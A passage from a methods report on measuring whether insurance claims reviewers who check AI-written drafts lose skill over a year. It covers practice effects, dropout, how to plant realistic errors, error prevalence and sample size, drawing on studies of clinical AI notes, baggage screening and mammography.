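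A 10-point practice gain would hide half of a 20-point loss. AI users who start at 80% would score 70% at month 12, and the insurer might conclude that they had lost only 10 points. But the solo group would have risen from 80% to 90%, so comparing the groups would still show the full 20-point loss. This works only if both groups gain equally from practice and have room to improve. If everyone starts at 95%, the solo group can't gain 10 points, and the study will underestimate the loss.

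Scharfen, Jansen and Holling discuss three possible reasons for practice gains: people may get better at the skill, become less anxious and more familiar with the format, or learn things that help only on that test. The third is a particular problem for error tests. A reviewer who remembers that the previous test had errors in several flood claims will look for flood claims, and may miss other errors as often as before.

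Parallel versions of the test reduce this problem. The insurer could write four versions and rotate them, so that in each group ten reviewers take them in the order A, B, C, D, ten in the order B, C, D, A, and so on. Each version then appears equally often at every wave, so a harder version can't be mistaken for a decline in skill. Keeping the four versions fixed also stops changes in the AI's errors from affecting the scores.

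Alternate versions of a test need to differ in more than names and dates. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average practice gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations with identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 with alternate ones, but alternate questions that differ only on the surface barely reduce the gain. In the working memory studies, alternate versions made little difference (0.30, against 0.32 with identical tests). A study that uses alternate versions therefore still needs a comparison group.

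Nahar and colleagues also paired their sets of materials so that an article with a faulty comment in one set had a sound comment in the other. The insurer could similarly prepare a correct and a faulty draft for the same claim and show each to different reviewers. This would prevent an unusually difficult claim from always appearing with an error.

### Feedback and a group tested only at the end

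Reviewers should not find out which planted errors they missed until the study is over. *Retesting in selection*, a meta-analysis covering 134,436 people, found larger practice gains when people also received coaching. Telling reviewers after each test that they overlooked two late filings would be a form of coaching, and might help AI users most because they get little other practice. Ordinary feedback from customers and managers should continue, since it is part of the working conditions being studied.

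Even without feedback, the tests may affect the groups differently. AI users who see 20 wrong drafts in one sitting may start checking more carefully at work, while the solo group has no AI drafts to check. The study would then underestimate the harm from using AI without regular tests.

A group tested only at the end can reveal this. The idea comes from the Solomon four-group design, which Trochim, in *Hybrid Experimental Designs*, describes as a way to deal with the effect of an earlier test on a later one. Two groups receive the treatment and two don't, and only one group of each kind takes the first test. The insurer could add 12 reviewers to each of its three groups and test them only at month 12. The results might look like this:

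| Detection rate at month 12 | AI users | Solo group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested four times | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Tested once, equal practice gains | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Tested once, larger gains for AI users | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

In the middle row, repeated testing raised both groups' scores by 10 points and did not distort the comparison. In the bottom row, it raised AI users' scores by 20 points and hid a third of the harm.

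Twelve people per group is enough only for a rough check. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the insurer could estimate the average practice gain across all three groups to within about 5 points, but the difference in gains between two groups only to within about 11. It would probably need more people to detect the ten-point difference in the bottom row.

### Reviewers who drop out

Some reviewers will leave before month 12. In the studies of working memory, average dropout was between 12% and 17% for designs with two to five tests. Dropout matters most if the weakest people leave, because the average score of those who remain is then too high to represent the whole group. In *Pattern and Rate of Cognitive Decline in Cerebral Small Vessel Disease*, a study of patients with damage to the brain's small blood vessels, 38% dropped out. Those who left tended to have poorer cognition, so the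 study probably understated the average decline.

Insurance reviewers would leave for other reasons, but the result could be similar. A manager might move reviewers who miss too many errors to other work, or those reviewers might avoid a test they expect to fail. Suppose eight of the 40 AI users leave, and they would have caught 40% of the errors at month 12. The remaining 32 catch 65%. The whole group would have averaged 60%, so dropout hides five points of the loss. If nobody leaves the solo group, the estimated effect of AI use shrinks by the same five points.

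The insurer can prevent some of this by giving the month 0 test before assigning anyone to a group, so that people who can't tolerate the testing will leave before they can unbalance the comparison. In *COCHLEA*, a study of older adults with hearing loss, 40 of the 54 withdrawals among people with cochlear implants happened at the first assessment, because participants found the tests and questionnaires too burdensome. The insurer should also keep testing reviewers who change jobs within the company and count them in their original group.

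When people still leave, the insurer should report how many left each group at each wave and why, and compare their earlier scores with those of the people who stayed. *Longitudinal Dopamine D2 Receptor Changes and Cerebrovascular Health in Aging* reports a comparison of this kind, with fairly small differences of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. But similar earlier scores are only partly reassuring, because a reviewer may have been average at month 6 and declined sharply before leaving at month 9.

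The insurer can therefore repeat the analysis with less favorable assumptions about the missing scores. It might first assume that the eight missing AI users would have matched their last result, and then that they would have scored 20 points lower. The second assumption lowers the average of the 40-person group by another four points. The insurer should also test the opposite case, in which the missing AI users do better than expected and the missing solo reviewers do worse. If the estimated decline disappears under one of these plausible assumptions, the study has not established it.

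## Choosing which errors to plant

The insurer's four test versions need 80 planted errors in total, and the detection rate will depend on which errors the insurer chooses as well as on its reviewers' skill. Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of false statements and 50% of omissions. They would score 72.5% on a test with 15 false statements and five omissions, but 57.5% on one with five false statements and 15 omissions. A change of mix between two waves could look like a loss of skill, so all four versions need the same mix. The insurer should also report a separate rate for each kind of error, because reviewers may get worse at catching one kind but not another.

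### Real AI errors and inserted ones

The insurer can use mistakes its AI has made or write mistakes into correct drafts. Real errors are closer to what reviewers face at work, but they take a long time to find. If the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong, experts would have to check about 1,600 drafts against the claim files to find 80 errors. A real faulty draft may also contain a second mistake or concern an unusually difficult claim, which makes it hard to tell why reviewers missed the error.

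Researchers who insert an error know exactly what is wrong and can prepare a correct version that is otherwise identical. But they may insert mistakes the AI would never make, or leave traces such as a sudden change of style. Reviewers could then score well just by noticing signs of editing.

The corrections reviewers already make are the easiest source of real errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examines these corrections in medicine. But corrections record only the errors that somebody noticed, so a test built from them would leave out the kinds that reviewers already miss. Surveys of users have the same weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 AI-written notes, sorted the errors into four types (accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias) and rated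 the potential harm of each from 0 to 5. The insurer could use this classification, but it should have experts check a random sample of drafts in full.

Even real errors can result from a study's conditions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers recorded 15 cases where the AI filled a redacted part of the original note with invented details. A hospital that gave the AI complete notes would not see this mistake.

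Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model corrupt good chatbot answers in four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number for a related one, or reversing a logical condition. One deletion turned a database command that removed inactive accounts into one that removed every account. They then asked two models to improve the answers without telling them what was wrong. The larger model, which had also corrupted the answers, fixed 86% of the planted errors but only 70% of the problems that real users had complained about. The smaller one fixed 43% and 26%, respectively.

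This comparison is rough because the real problems came from different conversations, and the automatic scoring of whether a model had fixed them agreed poorly with human judgments. It also concerns AI models, and people may differ. Still, it gives the insurer reason to suspect that reviewers will do better on inserted errors than on real ones at work.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticize code and tested it both on bugs that people had inserted into ChatGPT's code and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. Several later projects used one kind of error or the other. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAWS and PaperAudit-Bench, which insert errors into scientific papers, and SPOT, which collects real errors from papers that journals later corrected or retracted.

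A reasonable compromise is to model the planted errors on real ones. Experts checking 1,000 drafts would find about 50 errors, which is too few to fill the tests but enough to show which kinds the AI makes. The insurer's writers could then reproduce those kinds in other claims.

### False statements and omissions

A reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing it with the claim file. An omission leaves nothing in the draft to compare, so the reviewer needs their own idea of what the draft should contain. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) make this point in *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. They also warn that clinicians may examine a fluent note less closely than a rough one.

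Omissions seem to be common in AI-written clinical notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that the AI invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues for these rates, which covered 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians also reported missing information more often than invented information in AI summaries of patients' charts.

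But the mix of errors depends on the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI that recorded medication histories from video. Of its 46 errors, 36 were wrong entries, such as an allergy to prawns recorded as no known allergies, and ten were omissions. The insurer needs to find out which errors its own AI makes.

The best evidence that omissions are hard to detect comes from AI judges, which are models that check another model's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error planted in one note. The judges also received the consultation transcripts. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge rated the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, with ties counting as half.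 For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

Fox and colleagues suggest that asking "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check. They got better results by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One such method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the correct notes. A claims reviewer can similarly go through the policy's exclusions and check whether the draft deals with each. Planting omissions therefore tests whether reviewers still work through a claim themselves or only read what the AI wrote.

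People may not find omissions any harder to catch than false statements, though. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. That study used a different task and different texts, so it doesn't settle the question. Still, the insurer should not assume that every omission will be hard to catch.

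Omissions also create two problems for whoever writes the test:

- **Experts disagree about what a text should include.** In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged 250 possible omissions that a detection tool had found in AI-written clinical summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of these meaningful, but they agreed on only 71. If half the insurer's experts would have left a fact out too, a reviewer who approves the draft has not clearly failed.
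- **The missing fact may still be there.** Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. They tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If the same share held for insurance drafts, the insurer would need about 70 attempts to get 40 usable omissions.

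### Surface slips and faults of reasoning

Spelling and grammar mistakes are among the easiest errors to plant. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, chose them because they are clear, easy to fix and unlikely to cause disagreement. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which offered up to five suggestions whenever they asked. Two in every five suggestions contained a deliberate mistake.

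In the study by Rismani and colleagues, 22.6% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the longer explanation contained a mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group (p = 0.08). The longer-explanation group's finished letters also had more errors for their length. The researchers had expected the longer explanation to make people more careful. These results are weak evidence that explanations make people less careful, because the comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory and a pilot with eight people showed the opposite pattern (11% with the longer explanation and 22% without).

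The experiment is more useful as evidence about surface errors. Both groups were evidently avoiding faulty suggestions, since they chose them less often than the 40% expected from picking at random. Most participants said afterwards that they had noticed the mistakes. Some had accepted a faulty suggestion and then corrected it, so accepting a suggestion did not always mean missing the error. Others may have noticed a mistake without caring enough to fix it. The group whose letters had more grammar mistakes did about as well as the other on relevance, flow and tone.

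If the insurer planted misspellings, it would learn whether reviewers read the draft closely, but not whether they know the flood exclusion. A reviewer could become a better proofreader while getting worse at judging claims. Misspellings are also unrealistic because AI models now rarely make them; Rismani and colleagues had to ask a model to put them in.

A reasoning error is closer to what the insurer wants to test. Suppose a draft correctly reports that a storm passed on Monday and that the customer found a leak in a 25-year-old roof on Tuesday, then concludes that the storm caused the leak. A good reviewer would ask whether the roof was already leaking before the storm.

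Another good reviewer might accept the conclusion, though. Ebadian and colleagues had this problem when they asked specialists to check research plans with planted flaws. In most of the cases they rejected, the specialists agreed that the method had changed but not that the plan had clearly become worse. The insurer should therefore plant only faults that reviewers can confirm from the claim file. In the roof example, it could add an inspection report from the previous month that mentions the leak.

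### Where the evidence of the error is

Some errors are visible in the draft itself, while a silent one requires the reviewer to look in the claim file or draw on their own knowledge:

| Evidence of the error | Example | What catching it takes | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | The payment doesn't match the calculation above it | Reading closely | Reviewers can score well without knowing the policy rules |
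| In the claim file | The draft gives the wrong cause of the damage | Opening the file and comparing | Reviewers may miss it because they are short of time |
| In neither | The draft applies a rule that a new law has replaced | Knowing the current rule | Reviewers who never learned the rule may seem to have forgotten it |

A test with all three kinds of error can help explain a decline. If AI users get worse only at catching errors that require outside knowledge, they have probably forgotten some rules. If they also start missing payments that don't match the calculation, they are probably reading less closely. The labels and unaided claims in the insurer's tests address the same question, so the results should support the same explanation.

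Ebadian and colleagues required every planted flaw to be detectable from the text they provided. This is fairer to the reviewer, but an insurer following this rule would exclude the errors most likely to reveal forgetting. The insurer could instead keep those errors and use the month 0 test to confirm that reviewers know the rules at the start. It would also have to make sure reviewers in every group hear about any change in the law during the year.

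### Trivial and harmful errors

A change of one word or letter can be dangerous. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". O'Kane and colleagues point out that "LR6" and "LL6" are teeth on opposite sides of the mouth. The insurer should therefore rate how harmful an error is separately from how easy it is to notice.

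A reviewer who lets a trivial error through may have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth correcting, so a test full of trivial errors partly measures how fussy reviewers are. Harmful errors reduce this problem, but some are so large that they are obvious. For example, some students noticed the error when the calculator gave a grandmother's age as 114.

Harm also varies with the type of error. O'Kane and colleagues report that 44% of sentences with invented content could have caused major harm if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of omissions. If the insurer compared serious false statements with minor omissions, it could not tell whether reviewers missed the omissions because the information was absent or because it mattered little.

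People who rate harm need written instructions. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models grading the importance of the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance (0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, agreement was 0.66, though this was for a different pair of models grading a different set of details. For most errors, the insurer can use a simpler measure of harm, the amount of money it or the customer would lose.

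### How benchmark builders made their errors

Some of the most detailed accounts of planting errors come from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The two described here have useful methods, but they tested AI reviewers rather than people, so the insurer can't use their scores to judge how many errors its staff should catch.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) listed 62 kinds of error in psychology research, from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about cause. Working with an AI model, he then planted ten errors in each of ten published papers. The first set was useless because the AI reviewers found the errors too easily. To make subtler errors, he deleted text as well as changing it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

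With the revised set, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. One was a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. It is debatable whether a reviewer who doesn't ask for such a statement has missed an error. Litvak spot-checked the errors rather than verifying all 100 by hand, so some may not have been valid.

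Ebadian and colleagues put more work into checking their planted errors. They used AI to extract experiment plans from published machine learning papers and plant one flaw in each, for example by giving one method more tuning than the method it was compared with. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. Automatic checks rejected a pair of original and altered plans if the edit did not really change the experiment, if the flaw was impossible to detect from the text, or if something gave away which version was altered. The finished benchmark has 1,858 pairs.

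They then asked people with graduate training in machine learning to validate a sample in two stages:

1. The validator saw the two plans in random order, with the differences highlighted, chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear, and gave reasons.
2. The validator then learned which plan was the original and what the intended flaw was, and labeled the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid.

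The order matters because someone who already knows the intended answer may talk themselves into agreeing with it. Validators accepted 166 of the 210 pairs they reviewed. The sample overrepresented hard pairs, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid.

Validators accepted only 66% of the pairs that three leading AI models all got wrong, compared with 93% of those that at least two got right. A planted error that nobody catches may be very subtle, or it may not be an error at all. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the kind of task matters too. When they checked by hand, 92% of the corrupted answers to technical and other hard questions were actually wrong, compared with only 59% of the corrupted creative writing.

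Validation does not show how hard an error is for a working reviewer to catch. Ebadian and colleagues' validators knew that one plan in each pair was flawed and could see exactly where the two differed. The AI models in that study were also 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when rating each plan separately than when comparing the two. An insurance reviewer sees one draft and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, so the insurer also needs a pilot.

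### Making and testing the insurer's errors

The insurer could prepare its errors in six steps:

1. Have experts check a random sample of 1,000 AI drafts against the claim files and record every error.
2. Classify each error by the distinctions above and estimate what it would cost.
3. Choose new claims and write a correct draft and a faulty draft for each, identical except for the error. Check the correct drafts as well. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If a supposedly correct draft contains a real mistake, a reviewer who catches it will be scored as raising a false alarm.
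4. Have at least two experts confirm each error in two stages, as Ebadian and colleagues did with one validator per pair.
5. Pilot the drafts with reviewers who will not take part in the study, showing them one draft at a time.
6. Drop the errors that nobody or everybody catches.

Without a pilot, it is hard to guess how difficult an error will be to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of errors that people resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across coding tasks. AI models are a poor substitute for human reviewers in a pilot, because an error that is hard for a model to catch may be easy for a person.

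For example, a customer claims $12,000 for water damage, of which a burst pipe caused $9,000 in the kitchen and river water caused $3,000 in the basement. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods, and the customer pays the first $500 of any claim. In the correct draft, the insurer rejects the basement damage under the flood exclusion and pays $8,500. The insurer's writers prepare three faulty versions, each with a payment of $11,500. Since every faulty version overpays by $3,000, the size of the overpayment can't explain why people catch some errors more often than others.

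| Version | What is wrong with the draft | Reviewers who caught it in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | It rejects the basement damage and calculates $8,500, but the payment line shows $11,500 | 20 of 20 |
| False cause | It attributes the basement water to the burst pipe, although the adjuster's report in the file blames the river | 15 of 20 |
| Omission | It approves "water damage to kitchen and basement" and leaves out the river and the flood exclusion | 9 of 20 |

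Suppose the experts found two problems before the pilot. One noticed that the omission draft still listed a river-level reading among its documents, which gave away the missing fact, so the writers removed that entry. Another thought the pipe might also have leaked into the basement. The writers added to the file a plumber's report that ruled this out, and the experts then agreed that all three versions were wrong.

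Sixty reviewers took part in the pilot, 20 for each version. The mismatch was too easy to catch to reveal a modest loss of skill, so the insurer drops it from the scored test, though it could keep a few such errors to check that people are reading the drafts. An error that 20 out of 20 people catch could still have a true detection rate as low as about 86%. The difference between the false cause and the omission is uncertain by nearly 30 points either way, so the insurer can't conclude from this one claim that omissions are harder to catch in general.

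If nobody had caught the omission, the insurer should first have asked the experts to look at it again. If they still considered it a clear error, the failure to catch it would be a serious finding about the insurer's current checks, and managers should be told. But the omission would be no use for measuring decline, because a detection rate of zero can't fall any further.

Every reviewer takes all four test versions during the year and might recognize a claim that appears twice, so only one of the two remaining drafts can go into the tests. The insurer should choose the draft with the kind of error it still needs to match the mix its experts found in the AI's real drafts, though this mix may change as the AI changes. It should also aim for an average detection rate of about 80% in the pilot, which leaves room for scores to fall with lost skill or rise with practice.

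## Deciding how many errors to plant and how often

The insurer's AI gets 5% of its drafts wrong, but a quarter of the drafts in each test contain a planted error. At the real rate, an 80-draft test would contain only four errors, and a reviewer who caught three in one test and two in the next would seem to have dropped from 75% to 50%. Including 20 errors at the real rate would take 400 drafts, which is four weeks' work for each reviewer. Planting errors at a higher rate gives better data, but reviewers who keep finding errors may start checking more carefully than they normally do.

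### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have mostly studied this problem with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed the target about four times as often when it was in 1% of bags as when it was in 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

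*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present (by an average of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Still, if the insurer planted fewer errors at month 12 than at month 0, its reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them, even with no loss of skill.

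The insurer can't correct for this with a standard adjustment. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right, and insurance reviewers seldom get that feedback. They also describe sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback shifted the opposite way, counting more borderline items as the rare kind. Judging a draft involves both searching and sorting, so it's hard to predict how reviewers would respond to a change in the error rate. Keeping the rate the same at every wave and in every group is safer.

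The rate of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the insurer's AI almost never overlooks a late filing, reviewers may miss that error even if they catch many others.

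Visual search differs from the insurer's case because nobody has checked the bag first. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied 40 people who had an automated system to rely on during four 30-minute sessions of a computer flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

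After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. For some of them, reliability was constantly low, so predictability seems to matter as well as rarity. But when monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not. This is a problem for the insurer's tests, because a reviewer who does nothing but check drafts may show none of the complacency they would show at a busy desk.

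The first error after a long run of good drafts is hard to study because each reviewer can encounter it only once. In the insurer's tests, the first error comes after about three correct drafts on average, which is far too soon for reviewers to have come to trust the AI. The insurer could instead place one error after several hundred correct drafts, much as a mammography experiment gave its readers a run of correct suggestions before the wrong ones. Experts would first have to remove the AI's real errors from the run. With 40 reviewers and one error each, the detection rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. A second error soon afterwards would not measure the same thing, because people can become more alert for a while after noticing a failure.

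### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer who checks less when errors are rare may just be using time sensibly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes lost when an error gets through. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten minutes to fix it, while an escaped error costs 600 minutes of work later on. The error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile is then:

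Break-even error rate = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Below this rate, the reviewer should approve everything unread. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. For a reviewer whose skill never changes, Lijo's formulas give these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 minutes | 97% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 83% |
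| 1% | Under 1 minute | 15% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% |

If the AI improved from 5% errors to 1%, this reviewer's detection rate would fall from 83% to 15%. The share of drafts that went out with an error would stay at 0.85%, so the insurer would be no worse off and would save about eight minutes of checking per draft. A researcher who looked only at the detection rate would mistake the drop for a collapse in skill.

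The model assumes that reviewers know the error rate and care about consequences for other people. Real reviewers who have a daily quota and never hear about the errors they missed might check much less than the model recommends.

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers. He had one AI check short financial briefs written by another, and told it in the prompt what each check and each escaped error would cost. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was only 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was doing arithmetic with costs it had been given, so the result is not direct evidence of how people check.

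Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate could still affect the insurer's results. If AI users expect few errors in a test and the solo group expects many, the two groups may put different amounts of effort into checking. The insurer should tell everyone the same thing before every test, such as that some of the drafts contain errors, without saying how many.

### How planted errors change reviewers' behavior

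Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets to make people find more of the real ones. In their first experiment, students searched 250 displays of letters for a T that was present 10% of the time. The researchers then mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, raising the overall rate to 25%. The students found more of the original targets and hardly ever raised a false alarm. The insurer's AI users would see a larger increase, from errors in 5% of drafts in their daily work to 25% in a test.

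The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of target that Becker and colleagues planted often. In another experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O, and one letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Students' detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be due to chance. When students got no feedback on the planted displays, detection of the rarer letter did not improve.

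Finding letters on a screen is much simpler than judging a claim, and Becker and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to more complex work. But if the same thing happens with drafts, an insurer that plants a lot of missing flood exclusions will make its reviewers better at spotting them, and their scores would overstate how well they catch other errors. This is another reason to match the mix of planted errors to the AI's real ones.

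Visible errors also lower people's willingness to rely on an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. A random price decided whether each bid succeeded, and successful bidders paid that price instead of their bid, so people had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them. The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

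These differences are statistically significant but small. At the success rates in the demonstrations, a chance at $0.50 would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Actual bids fell much less, although the comparison is rough because success also depended on the instructions people wrote. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones ($0.23 versus $0.25).

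A bid measures whether people want to use a tool, and someone who still wants to use it may check its work more carefully. Anthis and colleagues also made every error obvious, whereas insurance reviewers can react only to the planted errors they notice. The reviewers who catch the most errors may therefore become the most wary, which would exaggerate the difference between them and the other reviewers.

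### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted false threats during live screening for at least two decades. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. In 2003, US airports were not yet using the system, but *Airport Passenger Screening* noted that the Transportation Security Administration planned to activate it fully.

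*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes of showing screeners false threats: to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback that real work almost never provides, and to produce a score for each screener. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose score falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In the United States, where the target score is secret, a low monthly score can also lead to retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from GAO, the federal audit office.

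One dispute is whether the images look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 images from a European airport and considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Others showed an object that seemed to pass through something else in the bag. The problem was much worse for loose items in a tray (65% unrealistic) than for bags and suitcases (8%).

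Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the false threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a score on planted threats as the detection rate for real ones. The scores may still help compare people, because screeners who do better on false threats also do better on a separate certification test.

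Researchers also disagree about whether planting threats helps screeners find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in the laboratory, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms, which the planted displays in Becker and colleagues' experiments did not.

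Outside researchers can't easily settle this with data from US airports, because the performance data are secret. The government's national database was also incomplete. GAO found that in every year it examined, some airports had not sent in their results, partly because of incompatible software.

Airports want their screeners to stay alert, so it makes sense for them to reveal each false threat immediately. The insurer should not do the same, because it is measuring its reviewers rather than training them.

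### Planting errors in live work or in a separate test

The best direct comparison comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

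The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in live work and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in live work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the rarity of cancer, but the two settings differed in other ways. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no real patients waiting. An ideal experiment would change only the rate, but Evans and colleagues considered this impossible. If 10% of live cases had cancer, the radiologists would know at once that something was wrong, and a laboratory session at the real rate would require thousands of normal cases.

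Live planting would give the insurer a more realistic result, but from far less data. In the study by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases, so the whole practice had to be treated as a single reader. The insurer's reviewers handle about 400 drafts a month, roughly 20 of them wrong. Planting four errors a month would raise the error rate from 5% to about 6%, but planting 20 would nearly double it. Spreading 20 errors over five months would keep the rate at about 6%, but the insurer could no longer tell whether a score reflected the reviewers' performance in month 3 or month 6.

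Live planting also requires more safeguards. Evans and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and the radiologists gave written consent, although nobody told them which cases were inserted. The insurer's reviewers could likewise consent at the start to planted errors appearing at any time during the year. Managers should promise not to use the results to judge individuals, because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to hunt for planted errors or leave the study.

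A planted error must never reach a customer. Evans and colleagues gave the inserted cases fictitious names and numbers, attached suitable records and blocked the results from any official report. The insurer could use invented claims in the same way and have its payment system hold every decision on them. Altering a draft for a real customer would be riskier, because if the hold failed, a wrong payment could go out. But a reviewer who looks up an invented policyholder in another system and finds nothing will know that the claim is fake.

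The radiologists learned that a case had been inserted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, so they got feedback on cases they flagged but not on cancers they missed. The insurer can usually avoid giving even this feedback, because a reviewer who sends a draft back for correction doesn't need to know that the error was planted. If the reviewer is about to phone the customer or alert the fraud team, someone has to intervene and explain. The other reviewers can find out after the study ends.

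A separate test is easier to run safely and gives each reviewer the same number of errors at a known date. The insurer should use it to measure change, and should also plant a few errors in live work as a check. Suppose AI users catch 80% of errors in the test at both month 0 and month 12, but their detection rate for live errors falls from 70% to 50%. The test alone would miss this decline because reviewers can still catch errors as well as before when they know they are being tested.

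### How many errors and reviewers are enough

Suppose 40 AI users each receive four planted errors, and together they catch 60% of them. If the 160 responses were independent, the standard error of the detection rate would be 3.9 percentage points. But some reviewers are better than others, so one person's responses tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. It is 0 if catching one error doesn't predict whether the same reviewer will catch the next, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing.

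With a correlation of 0.2, the calculation goes as follows:

- Design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6
- Effective number of responses = 160 / 1.6 = 100
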